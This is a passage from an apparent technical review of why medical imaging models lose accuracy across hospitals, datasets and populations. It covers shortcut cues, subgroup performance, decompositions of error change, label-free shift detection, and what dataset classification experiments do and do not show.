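Even so, at the original threshold of 0.5, the model's false-alarm rate rose from 4% in the home set (23 of about 590 bleed-free scans) to 21% in New Delhi (57 of 275). Prevalence was about 41% in both sets, so the fall in positive predictive value from 0.94 to 0.75 came almost entirely from the higher false-alarm rate.

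A simpler version of the model flagged a scan if any one slice looked positive, and this wrongly flagged 61% of the New Delhi scans without bleeding. Those scans have about 218 slices each, compared with about 35 where the model was developed, which gives more chances for a false alarm. But the slice count can't be the whole explanation. The Iraqi scans averaged only 37 slices, and the simpler version wrongly flagged 25 of the 39 without bleeding.

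The same pattern appears in all three types of image. Each row below is a single example, and the rows use different tasks and methods for choosing the threshold.

| Study | Model and move | AUROC | Specificity at the original threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafferty and Rajan | ResNet-50, ChestX-ray14 to PadChest | 0.91 to 0.88 | 76% to 18% |
| Moffett and colleagues | VGG-16, Duke to Emory | 0.88 to 0.80 | 83% to 43% |
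| Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina | Full model, training institutions to New Delhi | 0.98 to 0.91 | 96% to 79% |

In each case the model still ranked patients far better than chance, but its scores had risen relative to the threshold. Staff at the new hospital would first notice this as a large number of false alarms.

### Hospital markers and medical devices

Shortcuts are a common explanation for why models do worse at other hospitals. Staff often add letters or symbols to X-rays, and these differ from place to place. Rafferty and Rajan found that a network could tell almost perfectly which of the four collections an X-ray came from, so the images contain cues that a model could use.

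In Zech and colleagues' early pneumonia study, a network could score well on pooled X-rays just by recognizing the hospital, because pneumonia was much more common in Mount Sinai's labels (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%). If the pool held equal numbers of X-rays from each hospital, about 97% of the pneumonia cases would come from Mount Sinai, along with 40% of the other X-rays. A network that only gave every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH X-ray would have an AUROC of 0.78 on this pool. That is higher than the real NIH network's AUROC on its own hospital's X-rays, even though the hypothetical network could not tell which patients had pneumonia within either hospital.

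Some early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of this problem. The X-rays of infected patients came from one collection and the comparison X-rays from another, so a model could score perfectly on test images from the same collections just by recognizing which collection each image came from. Testing within a single hospital exposes this flaw. Zech and colleagues' jointly trained network passed that test at both hospitals, so it had learned more than how to tell the hospitals apart.

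Hospital markers are a weaker explanation for Rafferty and Rajan's results. Each of their diagnostic networks learned from a single hospital, and a marker that appears on every X-ray from that hospital can't help to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A network could still use cues that vary between the hospital's patients. For example, doctors treat some collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a model could learn to find the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then do well on already treated patients and miss those who still needed a diagnosis. A model could similarly learn to find pacemakers instead of signs of heart disease.

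*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) looked for this effect with small classifiers built on the features of MedCLIP, a model for chest X-rays. On ChestX-ray14, the AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, so the classifier clearly didn't need a drain. The small gap is weaker evidence that drains had no influence, because drains can't help rank patients within a group where everyone or no one has one. A model that relied on drains alone would score 0.5 in both groups. Relying on drains becomes a danger when a group includes patients with and without them.

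Removing shortcuts in the background doesn't necessarily prevent a drop in performance. Moffett and colleagues gave one of their networks, IAIA-BL, extra training to base its decisions on the lesion. At Emory, essentially all of the image area it relied on lay inside the box that radiologists had drawn around the lesion, yet its AUROC for malignancy still fell by 0.10. Emory's boxes were looser than Duke's, which inflates this measure, but Moffett and colleagues reasonably conclude that distracting background was not the main cause. Either the appearance of the lesions or the way the machines captured them must have changed.

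### Age, sex and ethnicity

Rafferty and Rajan also compared age and sex groups, using a DenseNet-161 for each of the three collections where they had this information. The table gives AUROC, with the group's share of the X-rays in brackets.

| Group | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.798 (34%) | 0.901 (45%) | 0.913 (53%) |
| Men | 0.853 (66%) | 0.933 (55%) | 0.958 (47%) |
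| Under 40 | 0.597 (19%) | 0.851 (32%) | 0.682 (6%) |
| 40 to 64 | 0.883 (49%) | 0.938 (56%) | 0.966 (31%) |
| 65 and over | 0.746 (32%) | 0.612 (12%) | 0.824 (63%) |

They attribute the lower scores to smaller shares of the training data. This fits the older patients in ChestX-ray14, but the PadChest results contradict it. People aged 65 and over make up most of PadChest and still score 0.142 below the middle group. Women are also a slight majority in PadChest but score below men. Older patients often have several conditions at once, which could make their X-rays harder to read even when the training data include many older patients.

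Some of the groups are also small. The test set contains a tenth of PadChest's X-rays, and people under 40 account for 6% of those, or about 130 images spread over six labels. Rafferty and Rajan give no confidence intervals. With so few images, a group's score could easily change by several hundredths in another sample.

These are differences between groups within one hospital's data. They lower a model's overall performance under a population shift, when the model moves to a place with more patients from a group it handles badly. A model with the CheXpert scores above would probably do worse overall at a clinic that mostly treats young adults, even if the clinic used the same machines.

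The VA study tested a change of this kind. The share of men rose from about half in the MIMIC-CXR training data to 93% at the VA, but the model performed similarly for men and women. Chandrashekar and colleagues credit the balanced training data. Similarly, Roschewitz and colleagues found that changing the share of women barely affected a pneumonia classifier's outputs. Scores at the VA were also fairly stable across age groups for most labels, despite the older population.

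The evidence on ethnicity is much more limited. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) used race and ethnicity records for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, but not for its other external collections, so fewer hospitals can be compared. The head CT study applied a model to scans from Iraq and India, but scanners, slice thickness and types of injury changed along with the population. In the mammography study, 41% of the test images at Duke and 48% at Emory were of Black patients, but Moffett and colleagues did not report accuracy by race. Emory had only 49 images of Black patients, so an estimate there would have been very rough.

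## How do shifts from data collection differ from shifts between sites or populations?

Collection-pipeline shifts can cost a model as much accuracy as shifts between sites or populations, but their causes, consequences and remedies differ.

| | Collection-pipeline shift | Site or population shift |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Selection of images, labelling rule, resizing, compression | Scanner, protocol, patients, prevalence |
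| What researchers know about the cause | Often a documented step that they can repeat or undo | Usually several changes at once, some of them unrecorded |
| Whether it persists in use | Selection effects end with the dataset, but processing differences can return | Lasts as long as the hospital keeps its equipment and patients |
| Which remedy fits | Reselect, relabel or reprocess the images | Recalibrate, reweight or train on local images |

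When a shift comes from data collection, researchers can repeat a documented step and measure its effect. Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes for ImageNetV2 and traced most of the accuracy drop to the matching step. Researchers can't test a shift between hospitals this way, because they can't rescan last year's patients at another hospital to find out which difference mattered.

File processing is the easiest cause of shift to isolate, because anyone can apply it to images they already have. *Augment like there's no tomorrow* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2022) applies a known change, such as JPEG compression, to every image in a test set. As with ImageNet-C, any change in the score must then come from the processing. But nobody can fully describe how the images in another hospital's test set were produced, so a model may fail or succeed on them without anyone learning why.

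This guarantee covers only the change the researchers applied. If compression lowers a model's score, the model is sensitive to compression, but compression may not cause any of its errors at a particular hospital.

A developer can train a model to be more robust to changes in how images are collected without knowing which changes will occur at a new hospital. Pohjonen and colleagues altered each training image of prostate tissue with two to five random changes to properties such as colour, sharpness and shape. The resulting networks' AUROC was up to 50 percentage points higher than that of networks trained with existing methods of altering images, though the typical difference was smaller. The method can't help when the labelling rule changes.

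The worker votes that shaped ImageNetV2 have no equivalent in use, because nobody votes on a photograph before an app classifies it. But processing can cause a new shift in use. This happens if a developer trains a model on shrunken, contrast-adjusted copies of X-rays and a hospital gives it files straight from the scanner.

### Hospital datasets contain both kinds

Each hospital dataset has its own labelling and export pipeline, so a comparison between hospitals also compares pipelines. The four public chest X-ray collections differ in both image processing and patients, and at the Boston VA, changing only the labelling program changed a model's scores. Unlike errors in a test set's labels, a difference in scanners will affect a clinic that adopts the model.

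*Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) sorts the shifts in six medical tasks into three classes. Technology shift covers new scanners or cameras and changes in software. Population shift covers differences in demographics, clinical setting, disease prevalence and season. Behaviour shift covers changes in what patients and clinicians do, including changes in incentives, clinical practice and terminology. The scores below are for the paper's standard baseline, a network trained first on ImageNet and then on the medical task, rather than for REMEDIS, the training method the paper introduces. The score for skin conditions is top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the true condition is among the model's top three predictions, and the other scores are AUROCs.

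| Task and move | Classes of shift | Original data | New data | New data, after local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, US to Australia and New Zealand | Technology, population | 0.900 | 0.738 | 0.839 |
| Retinal swelling, Thailand to Australia | Technology, population, behaviour | 0.887 | 0.685 | 0.761 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert to ChestX-ray14 | Technology, population | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.812 |
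| Cancer in lymph nodes, breast to bowel cancer patients | Technology, population | 0.856 | 0.757 | 0.892 |
| Bowel cancer survival, Graz, 1984–2007 to 2008–2013 | Technology, population, behaviour | 0.714 | 0.649 | 0.725 |
| Breast cancer on mammograms, UK to US | Technology, population, behaviour | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.727 |

No task has only one class of shift. A finer version of the classification has ten factors, such as a change of device or season, giving 60 entries across the six tasks. Of these, 17 are "unknown", including whether the scanners differed between the two chest X-ray collections. The two versions disagree in places. For bowel cancer survival, the overview lists a population shift, but the finer version confirms no population factor.

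The classification has no separate category for a change in who or what supplied the labels. Panels of dermatologists labelled the American skin photographs, while the labels from Australia and New Zealand came from biopsies. Part of the drop from 0.900 to 0.738 could therefore be annotation shift. This is less of a concern in the retinal task, because the labels in both countries came from scans of retinal thickness, with the same 300-micrometre cut-off for disease.

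The scores reported by Azizi and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that a shift with more classes is more severe. The retinal and survival tasks both have all three classes, but the AUROC fell by 0.202 in one and 0.065 in the other.

The last column of the table is more useful for judging how much the shift hurt performance. The network scored 0.152 lower on American mammograms than on British ones, but training on American images recovered only 0.027. Most of that drop may have come from harder cases, or the American training images may have included too few cancers to learn from. On lymph nodes, local training raised the AUROC by 0.135, more than the original drop of 0.099, so the drop alone understated how much the network could improve.

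### Dividing a drop between two causes

When a hospital finds that its model has got worse, it has to decide whether to look for more patients from an underrepresented group or revise its labels. The choice depends on how much the patient mix and the labels each contributed to the decline, which can be ambiguous even when every number is known.

Suppose a model errs on 5% of young patients and 20% of old patients, and 80% of patients are young. Its total error is 0.8 · 5% + 0.2 · 20% = 8%. The model is then used at a hospital where only 30% of patients are young and a new labelling rule raises the error in old patients to 30%. Total error is now 0.3 · 5% + 0.7 · 30% = 22.5%, a rise of 14.5 percentage points.

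If the patient mix changes first, under the original labelling rule, the error rises from 8% to 15.5%, so the mix accounts for 7.5 points. If the labelling rule changes first, the error rises only to 10%, because few patients are old yet. The change in the mix then adds 12.5 points.

| Order of the changes | Due to the patient mix | Due to the labelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 7.5 points | 7 points |
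| Rule first | 12.5 points | 2 points |
| Average | 10 points | 4.5 points |

The two orders differ by 5 points because the causes together add error that neither would add alone. The new rule raises the error rate on old patients by 10 points, and the share of old patients is 50 points higher at the new hospital, which gives 0.5 · 10 = 5.

The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. The causes' values add up to the whole change, and a cause that made no difference in any order gets zero. Splitting the joint 5 points equally is still a convention. A hospital that can change only its labelling rule would reduce the error by 7 points, from 22.5% to 15.5%, rather than the 4.5 points that the Shapley value assigns to the rule.

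### Comparing errors where the datasets overlap

In the example, both hospitals have young and old patients. In real data, one dataset may contain kinds of images that the other lacks, and then nobody can measure how the error on those images changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) addresses this problem with a third, shared distribution that gives more weight to the kinds of images common in both datasets.

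Let P be the training distribution, Q the new one and S the shared one. Write R_P(x) for the model's expected error on images like x under the training data's relation of label to image, and R_Q(x) for the same under the new relation. E_S[R_P] is then the average of R_P(x) over images drawn from S. The rise in error has three parts:

change in error = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

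The first term is large when images the model found hard in training are more common in the new data. Giving those images more weight in training may help. The middle term measures how much the relation between image and label has changed, and addressing it requires new labels or extra information about each case. The last term is large when the model does badly on images that were rare or absent in training, and addressing it requires collecting and labeling more of them.

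Cai and colleagues define the density of the shared distribution as

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

They estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. They then weight each training example by its estimated probability of coming from the new data, and each new example by its estimated probability of coming from the training data. With equal numbers from both hospitals in the example above, an old patient has a 78% chance of coming from the new hospital and a young one 27%. Weighting the training patients by these figures gives a shared distribution that is 58% young and 42% old. The rise of 14.5 points then splits into about 3.2, 4.2 and 7.1 points. The first and third parts come from the patient mix and total 10.3 points, close to its Shapley value of 10.

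The decomposition method worked on census data where Cai and colleagues had created the shifts themselves. A model that predicted employment without education as an input was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in the relation between the label and the inputs. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

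Each term is only loosely linked to its remedy. In another test, people aged 25 or under were merely overrepresented in the training data. The term for rare or unseen cases was the largest, at 5.2 points compared with 2.0 for familiar but harder cases, which would suggest collecting more data. But reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues recommend treating the two terms as similar in practice.

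They also applied the method to the WILDS satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and new ones from 2016 or later. They compared ordinary training with DANN, which also uses unlabelled new images to learn features that make training and new images hard to tell apart. The decomposition used each network's own features instead of the raw images.

| Source of the lost accuracy | Ordinary training | DANN |
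|---|---|---|
| More of the hard but familiar images | 2.82 points | 0.25 points |
| Changed relation of label to features | −0.04 points | 5.29 points |
| Rare or unseen images | 4.62 points | 1.49 points |
| Total | 7.40 points | 7.03 points |

DANN shrank the two terms for changed features from 7.44 points to 1.74, as its designers intended. But the term for a changed relation between features and label grew by almost as much, and DANN was no more accurate on the new images. This is probably because it gave similar features to training images and new images that show different kinds of land use.

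Both columns use the same images and labels, so a large middle term doesn't prove that annotators changed their rule. It can also mean that the network's features leave out something the label depends on.

The decomposition also compares only two datasets at a time and needs some overlap between them. It requires labels from the new source, though fewer than training a new model would take. It works only for metrics that are averages over individual cases, so a hospital could use it for the error rate but not directly for an F1 score.

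### What caused the drop on Camelyon17?

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values for the same purpose. They split the joint distribution into parts, estimate the model's performance with every combination of old and new parts, and average each part's effect over all the orders in which the parts could be switched from old to new. The mixed combinations don't exist as real datasets, so the method estimates performance on them by giving some training examples more weight.

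To attribute a rise in a model's error to particular shifts, the user must supply the direction of cause and effect, because the data alone generally can't reveal it. Zhang and colleagues construct two cases in which the error rises by exactly the same amount. In one, the label causes the input and the distribution of labels changes, so a correct attribution assigns the whole rise to the labels. In the other, the input causes the label and the distribution of inputs changes, so the whole rise should be assigned to the inputs.

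For the tissue slides of Camelyon17, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists had outlined the tumours by looking at the slides. Under this assumption, a drop in accuracy between hospitals can come from a change in the distribution of images, P(X), or in the relation of label to image, P(Y|X). They trained a linear classifier for each of the five hospitals, tested it at the other four, and attributed most of the accuracy drop to the change in P(X).

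This fits the known variation in slide staining between laboratories. It also supports remedies that need no new labels, such as altering the colours of training images. But the stain, the scanner and the patients all affect P(X), and the analysis can't separate their effects.

The result also depends on the features. The classifiers were trained on features from a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. In the satellite experiment, using a different set of features moved more than 5 points from one cause to another, so a network trained on the slides themselves might give a different split.

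Another weakness is that the method assumes every kind of image at the new hospital also occurs at the old one. It weights each image by the probability that it came from the new hospital divided by the probability that it came from the old one. An image with a 99% chance of coming from the new hospital therefore counts 99 times as much as one that is equally likely to have come from either. When the hospitals are easy to tell apart, a few unusual images can dominate the estimate. Zhang and colleagues report some variance in their weights. The weights in Cai and colleagues' method can't exceed one before rescaling, which makes the estimate steadier.

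With tabular records, researchers can attribute a drop in performance to individual variables. Zhang and colleagues removed some of the older patients from a Midwestern dataset, trained a model on the rest to predict deaths in intensive care, and tested it on patients in the South. They attributed 29.5% of the rise in the Brier score to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data cut the performance gap by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern patients. A similar analysis of an image dataset would need equally detailed records, for example of scanner settings.

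### Identifying the type of shift without labels

A hospital that has just installed a model usually has no labels for its new images, so it can't measure a drop in performance, let alone work out how much of it each kind of shift caused. It may still be able to tell which kind of shift it faces, which matters because the wrong correction can do harm. Suppose a new scanner makes lungs look cloudier and a pneumonia model's scores rise. If the hospital corrected for a change in prevalence, it would take the higher scores as a sign of more disease and raise the predicted probabilities further.

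Roschewitz and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes by separating prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two. They compare a batch of new images with a reference set from the data used to validate the model:

1. They test whether the model's outputs differ between the two sets, and whether general image features do. The features come from a separate network trained without labels. If neither test finds a difference, the procedure stops.
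2. They estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resample the reference set to match it.
3. They compare the image features again. If the difference has gone, they conclude that only prevalence changed.
4. If the features still differ, they look at the outputs. A difference in outputs that was there before the resampling and has now disappeared points to a mixed shift. Otherwise they conclude that it is covariate shift alone.

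The tests used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. For each setting, 200 test sets were drawn with a known shift. The table gives averages over datasets and strengths of shift. Acquisition shift here means a change of scanner or, for retinal images, a change in the collection they came from.

| Actual shift | New images per test | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
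| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Acquisition | 500 (1,000 for mammograms) | 89% |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 85% |

The procedure's accuracy varied most on mixed shifts. When the scanner and prevalence changed together, it identified all of the shifts on retinal images, but only 79% on mammograms and 77% on X-rays from PadChest. When the share of women and prevalence changed together, it identified 97% on one X-ray dataset and 75% on PadChest.

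These are good results for a method that needs no new labels or further training, but the procedure can still misclassify a scanner change as a change in disease prevalence. If the new scanner raises the model's scores, the prevalence estimate may rise too, and resampling could then make the outputs match. Because the image features would still differ, the procedure would report a mixed shift even though prevalence had stayed the same.

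The procedure also can't separate a change of scanner from a change of patients, as Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest adding records such as patients' age and sex. In the retinal test, the images came from three public collections in India, France and the United States, and ranged from high-quality photographs to phone pictures. The procedure correctly reported covariate shift every time with only 250 images, but it couldn't separate the effects of the cameras, the patients and the way each project assembled its collection, because all three had changed together.

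## Can a network tell which dataset an image came from, and what does that show?

If two collections of images differ, a network should be able to learn which of them an image came from. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros made this a task called "Name That Dataset", now usually known as dataset classification. They trained a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier, on hand-designed measurements of images from 12 widely used datasets. Its accuracy was well above chance, although fair samples of the same visual world should have been hard to tell apart. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026), Torralba and Efros attributed the accuracy to differences in scene content, photographic style and framing.

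### A repetition with web-scale datasets

Liu and He (2024) repeated the task in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with much larger and supposedly more varied collections. YFCC contains 100 million photographs from Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned images from across the internet, and DataComp has a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on a million images from each dataset and tested it on 10,000 others from each. Given a single image, the network identified the correct dataset 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

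Liu and He added LAION, ImageNet and a collection of Wikipedia images, then tried all 20 possible groups of three. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, depending on the group. The four groups below 80% all contain both DataComp and LAION, which draw on Common Crawl and went through similar filtering.

The choice of network mattered much less:

| Classifier | Accuracy on YFCC, CC and DataComp |
|---|---|
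| ConvNeXt, 27 million parameters | 84.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.8% |
| VGG-16 | 83.5% |
| Small vision transformer | 82.4% |
| AlexNet | 77.8% |
| ConvNeXt, 7,000 parameters | 72.4% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 45.4% |

The 20 researchers each classified 100 images and could browse labelled training images for as long as they liked. Only two of them scored above 50%, and the 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. The researchers looked for cues such as white backgrounds in DataComp and people or scenery in YFCC. A very small network, with only 7,000 parameters, beat them by 27 points, so at least some of the useful cues must be simple to compute but hard for people to notice.

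### Learned patterns and memorised images

A network can get training images right by memorising which dataset each one belongs to. To study this, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone, so the network could only tell them apart by memorising which images were in each. With up to 10,000 unaltered images per set, it reached 100% accuracy on its training images but only about 33% on held-out ones. With 100,000 images per set, training failed.

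With the real datasets, by contrast, training on more images raised accuracy on held-out images. So did random crops and other alterations to the training images, which make individual images harder to memorise. With 10,000 images per dataset, these alterations raised accuracy from 43.2% to 72.4%. The network must therefore have learned patterns that also appear in new images from the same dataset.

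Memorising near-copies of images is unlikely to explain most of the result, because a network with 7,000 parameters can't memorise three million images. Near-copies could appear in both the training and test data of a real dataset, and memorising would then help on the test. The control doesn't rule this out, because its near-copies would fall into the three sets at random.

The control shows that a pattern exists but doesn't identify it, because a difference in either subject matter or file processing would produce the same result.

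### Which information is enough

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed most of the information from each image and trained new classifiers on what was left. Their network identified the correct dataset for 82.0% of the original images, slightly less than Liu and He's network because theirs had a shorter training time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
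|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1% |
| Map showing the class of object at each pixel | 69.8% |
| Long computer-written caption | 66.1% |
| Short computer-written caption | 63.8% |
| Boxes labelled with the names of objects | 61.9% |
| Original pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |

Even the average colour of an image helps a network identify its dataset, mainly because YFCC's photographs are darker. Overall layout adds little, since accuracy stayed close to 82% when Zeng and colleagues cut images into 16-by-16-pixel patches and shuffled them.

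These figures show how accurately a network can identify the dataset from each kind of information alone. They aren't separate shares of the original 82%, because the kinds of information overlap. For example, a car's outline also reveals that the image contains a car. The figures also don't show which cues a network uses when all of them are available.

### The objection about resolution

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that the networks mostly rely on traces of an image's original size. Many DataComp images are only about 100 pixels across, while 640 pixels is common in CC. Developers resize all the images to the same dimensions before training, often 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging a small image blurs it, and shrinking a large one leaves different traces, so the original size can still affect the result.

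One test of whether the networks respond to an image's original size used computer-generated textures that contain no objects. Three networks trained on real images from the three datasets classified 75–83% of the 100-by-100-pixel textures as DataComp and 49–57% of the 640-by-640-pixel textures as CC. One network assigned 81% of the small textures to DataComp but only 23% of the large ones. This is good evidence that the networks respond to original size, but weaker evidence about how they classify real photographs, which have subject matter they could use instead.

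Another experiment shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Some of the drop probably comes from removing resizing traces, but shrinking also destroys real detail, such as small objects and text.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also shrank each image, enlarged it back to its original size and subtracted the result from the original. Networks trained only on these differences scored 88–89%, higher than networks trained on the images themselves. Saleknia and Sabokrou interpret this as evidence that traces of resizing are enough to identify the dataset. However, the difference image also contains the fine detail that shrinking removed, including the edges of objects, and Zeng and colleagues found that outlines are informative too. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of resizing from that of content.

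Several results are hard to explain by resolution alone. When Liu and He reduced all images to 64 by 64 pixels, a network trained on them still scored 78.4%. At that size few images need enlarging, so most of the blur that enlarging causes should be gone. Classification from captions alone gave 64–66%. Captions could carry some information about resolution if the captioning model mentioned blur or missed small objects, but this is unlikely to account for 30 points above chance.

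Zeng and colleagues also used a single image generator to make new pictures from the short captions, so none of the original pixels remained. A network still identified the original dataset 58.1% of the time.

Liu and He found another sign that the networks learn about content. They froze a network trained only to name the three datasets and fitted a simple classifier to its features. The classifier labelled 27.7% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 6.7% when the network had random weights. A network that had learned only to measure blur would probably have scored lower. The result is still far below the 68.0% reached with a network pretrained by a standard method without labels.

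### What clustering misses

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose clustering as a better measure of differences in content. They extract features from each image with DINOv2, compress these to 20 numbers, and cluster the images into three groups without using their source labels. They then match each group to a dataset to maximize accuracy. The accuracy was 46.95%, which they call near chance, and 40.0% without the compression.

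The clustering method ignores resizing traces. In a test on DataComp images and copies that another network had sharpened and enlarged, a DINOv2 network fine-tuned with labels separated the originals from the copies with 95.4% accuracy, while clustering scored 50.0%, which is chance.

But clustering ignores the alteration because it groups images by their largest differences, which are usually in subject matter. It can miss smaller differences in subject matter for the same reason. Suppose two datasets contain these shares of four subjects:

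| | Cats | Dogs | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Dataset B | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

An algorithm that sorts the images into two groups will probably separate animals from vehicles. Each dataset is half animals, so these groups match the datasets no better than chance. Yet labeling cats and cars "A" and dogs and trucks "B" identifies the correct dataset 80% of the time.

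Saleknia and Sabokrou anticipated that three groups might be too few and tried two to ten. They measured the match by normalized mutual information (NMI):

NMI = 2 · I / (H(groups) + H(datasets))

Here I is the information that an image's group gives about its dataset, and H is the uncertainty about an image's group or dataset. They multiply the result by 100, so a perfect match scores 100. The score was 6.6 with three groups and 7.4 with ten, and they conclude that finer groups give no more information about the dataset.

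This conclusion does not account for the score's denominator, which grows with the number of groups. If the groups are about equal in size, a score of 6.6 with three groups means I is about 0.10 bits, and a score of 7.4 with ten groups means I is about 0.18 bits. The ten groups are therefore nearly three quarters more informative than the three. Even 0.18 bits is small compared with the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three datasets, but ten groups are also few given the variety of images on the web.

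The remaining differences that Saleknia and Sabokrou describe are real differences in content. Among correctly grouped images, those from CC mostly showed people, clothing and indoor scenes, those from DataComp products and graphics, and those from YFCC outdoor scenes. About 85% of each dataset's correctly grouped images fit its theme, but this figure exaggerates how distinct the datasets are, because an image counts as correctly grouped only if it resembles the others in its dataset's group.

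The objection is correct that the 84.7% accuracy does not measure how much the datasets differ in content. But given the caption results, that difference is probably larger than clustering suggests.

### X-rays, mammograms and brain scans

Medical datasets are often even easier to identify. Rafferty and Rajan's source classifier, trained on the four public chest X-ray collections, had an overall F1 score of 0.993. CheXpert was the hardest source, but the classifier still recognized 89.7% of its images. Their example X-rays from all four collections have text on them, so letters and markers could have been enough to identify the source.

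Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tried to remove such cues. They took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of the same four collections, saved them with the same compression and size, and made sure no patient had images in both the training and test sets. They then cropped the images to the lungs and put black squares over the upper corners, where markers often appear. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100. Guessing would score about 25.

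| What the network received | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped X-ray | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| Lungs and heart only | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| Outlines of organs and other structures | 88.6 | 61.3 |
| Map of organs and other structures | 86.6 | 68.4 |
| Cropped X-ray, pixels shuffled | 62.5 | – |

A network therefore doesn't need markers to identify the dataset. Fine traces of resizing are also unlikely to be the main cue, because a ResNet-50 still scored 93.7 on X-rays shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Dack and Dai had given every image the same average brightness and contrast, so shuffling the pixels left only the finer distribution of light and dark. That distribution alone raised the score to 62.5.

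They conclude that brightness and texture drive the result and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. But the ResNet-50 scored 87–89 on maps and outlines, which contradicts the claim about anatomy. The shapes may reflect how staff took the X-rays more than how patients differ. The left lung fills 16.8% of the average PadChest image and 12–14% in the other collections, which could come from tighter framing. Dack and Dai also included X-rays taken from the front and from the back, and hospitals use these views in different proportions. Rafferty and Rajan used only one view and could still identify the sources, so a difference in views isn't necessary for telling them apart.

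Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, compared mammograms from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador with two outside collections, scanned film from the United States and digital images from China. They prepared all the images the same way and trained a simple classifier on features from a frozen network pretrained on mammograms. The classifier separated the sources with an average AUROC of 0.9998.

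Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues also tested whether adding outside cases would help a model find suspicious screening exams. Trained only on the Canadian images, the model had an AUROC of 0.737 on Canadian test images. This fell to 0.644 when the Chinese cases were added, 0.640 with the American cases, and 0.620 with both. The outside collections supplied only abnormal cases, so during training the model could use an image's source to predict its label. The researchers suggest that it learned to recognize the source instead of the disease.

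Their own results cast doubt on this. They also tested the models on mixed sets where all normal images were Canadian and many abnormal ones came from outside. Even if only half of the abnormal images came from outside, a model that recognized only the source would score 0.75, because it would rank that half above every normal image and the rest at random. The models actually scored about 0.65.

Another possible explanation is that the outside cases left too few Canadian ones in each training batch. Every batch had a fixed 20 abnormal images, and the Canadian programme had only 149 suspicious exams, compared with more than 1,600 cases in each outside collection. Most abnormal images in a batch would have come from elsewhere, and often shown more obvious disease. Adding normal images from the same outside sources would help separate these explanations.

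Classifiers can also identify which dataset a brain MRI scan came from, with 71.5% accuracy in work by Wachinger and colleagues that Saleknia and Sabokrou cite. Adjusting the data to reduce differences between sites made the sources harder to identify while preserving biological variation. The 71.5% can't be compared directly with the X-ray scores because the difficulty depends on how many datasets there are and how they differ.

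### What identifiability implies about accuracy

Dataset classification can limit how much accuracy a model could lose. Suppose images come equally often from an old and a new dataset, and the same image would have the same correct label in both. Take any diagnostic model and guess "new" whenever it makes a mistake and "old" whenever it is right. These guesses are correct with probability

½ + ½ · (error on new − error on old)

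If the best possible classifier for telling two datasets apart has accuracy a, a model's error can rise by at most 2a − 1 from one dataset to the other. If no classifier can beat guessing, a is 0.5 and the error can't rise at all. If a is 1, the limit is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. Near-perfect identification therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a diagnostic model will lose, if any.

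A trained network's accuracy gives only a lower estimate of a, the best accuracy possible at telling the two datasets apart, because a better network may exist. Recht and colleagues trained networks to separate the original CIFAR-10 test images from the rebuilt ones, and these were right at most 53.1% of the time. If 53.1% were the best possible, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier could fall by no more than 6.2 points from the original test set to the rebuilt one, but some classifiers lost up to 15. Either the networks missed a difference between the two sets of images, or the labels in the two sets followed slightly different rules.

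Networks can easily tell the four X-ray collections apart, but this doesn't show how well a model trained on one will work on another. The networks that Rafferty and Rajan trained on ChestX-ray14 performed almost as well on PadChest but fell to near chance on CheXpert. A hospital therefore couldn't predict whether a model would fail on its X-rays just from knowing that they were distinguishable from the training data.

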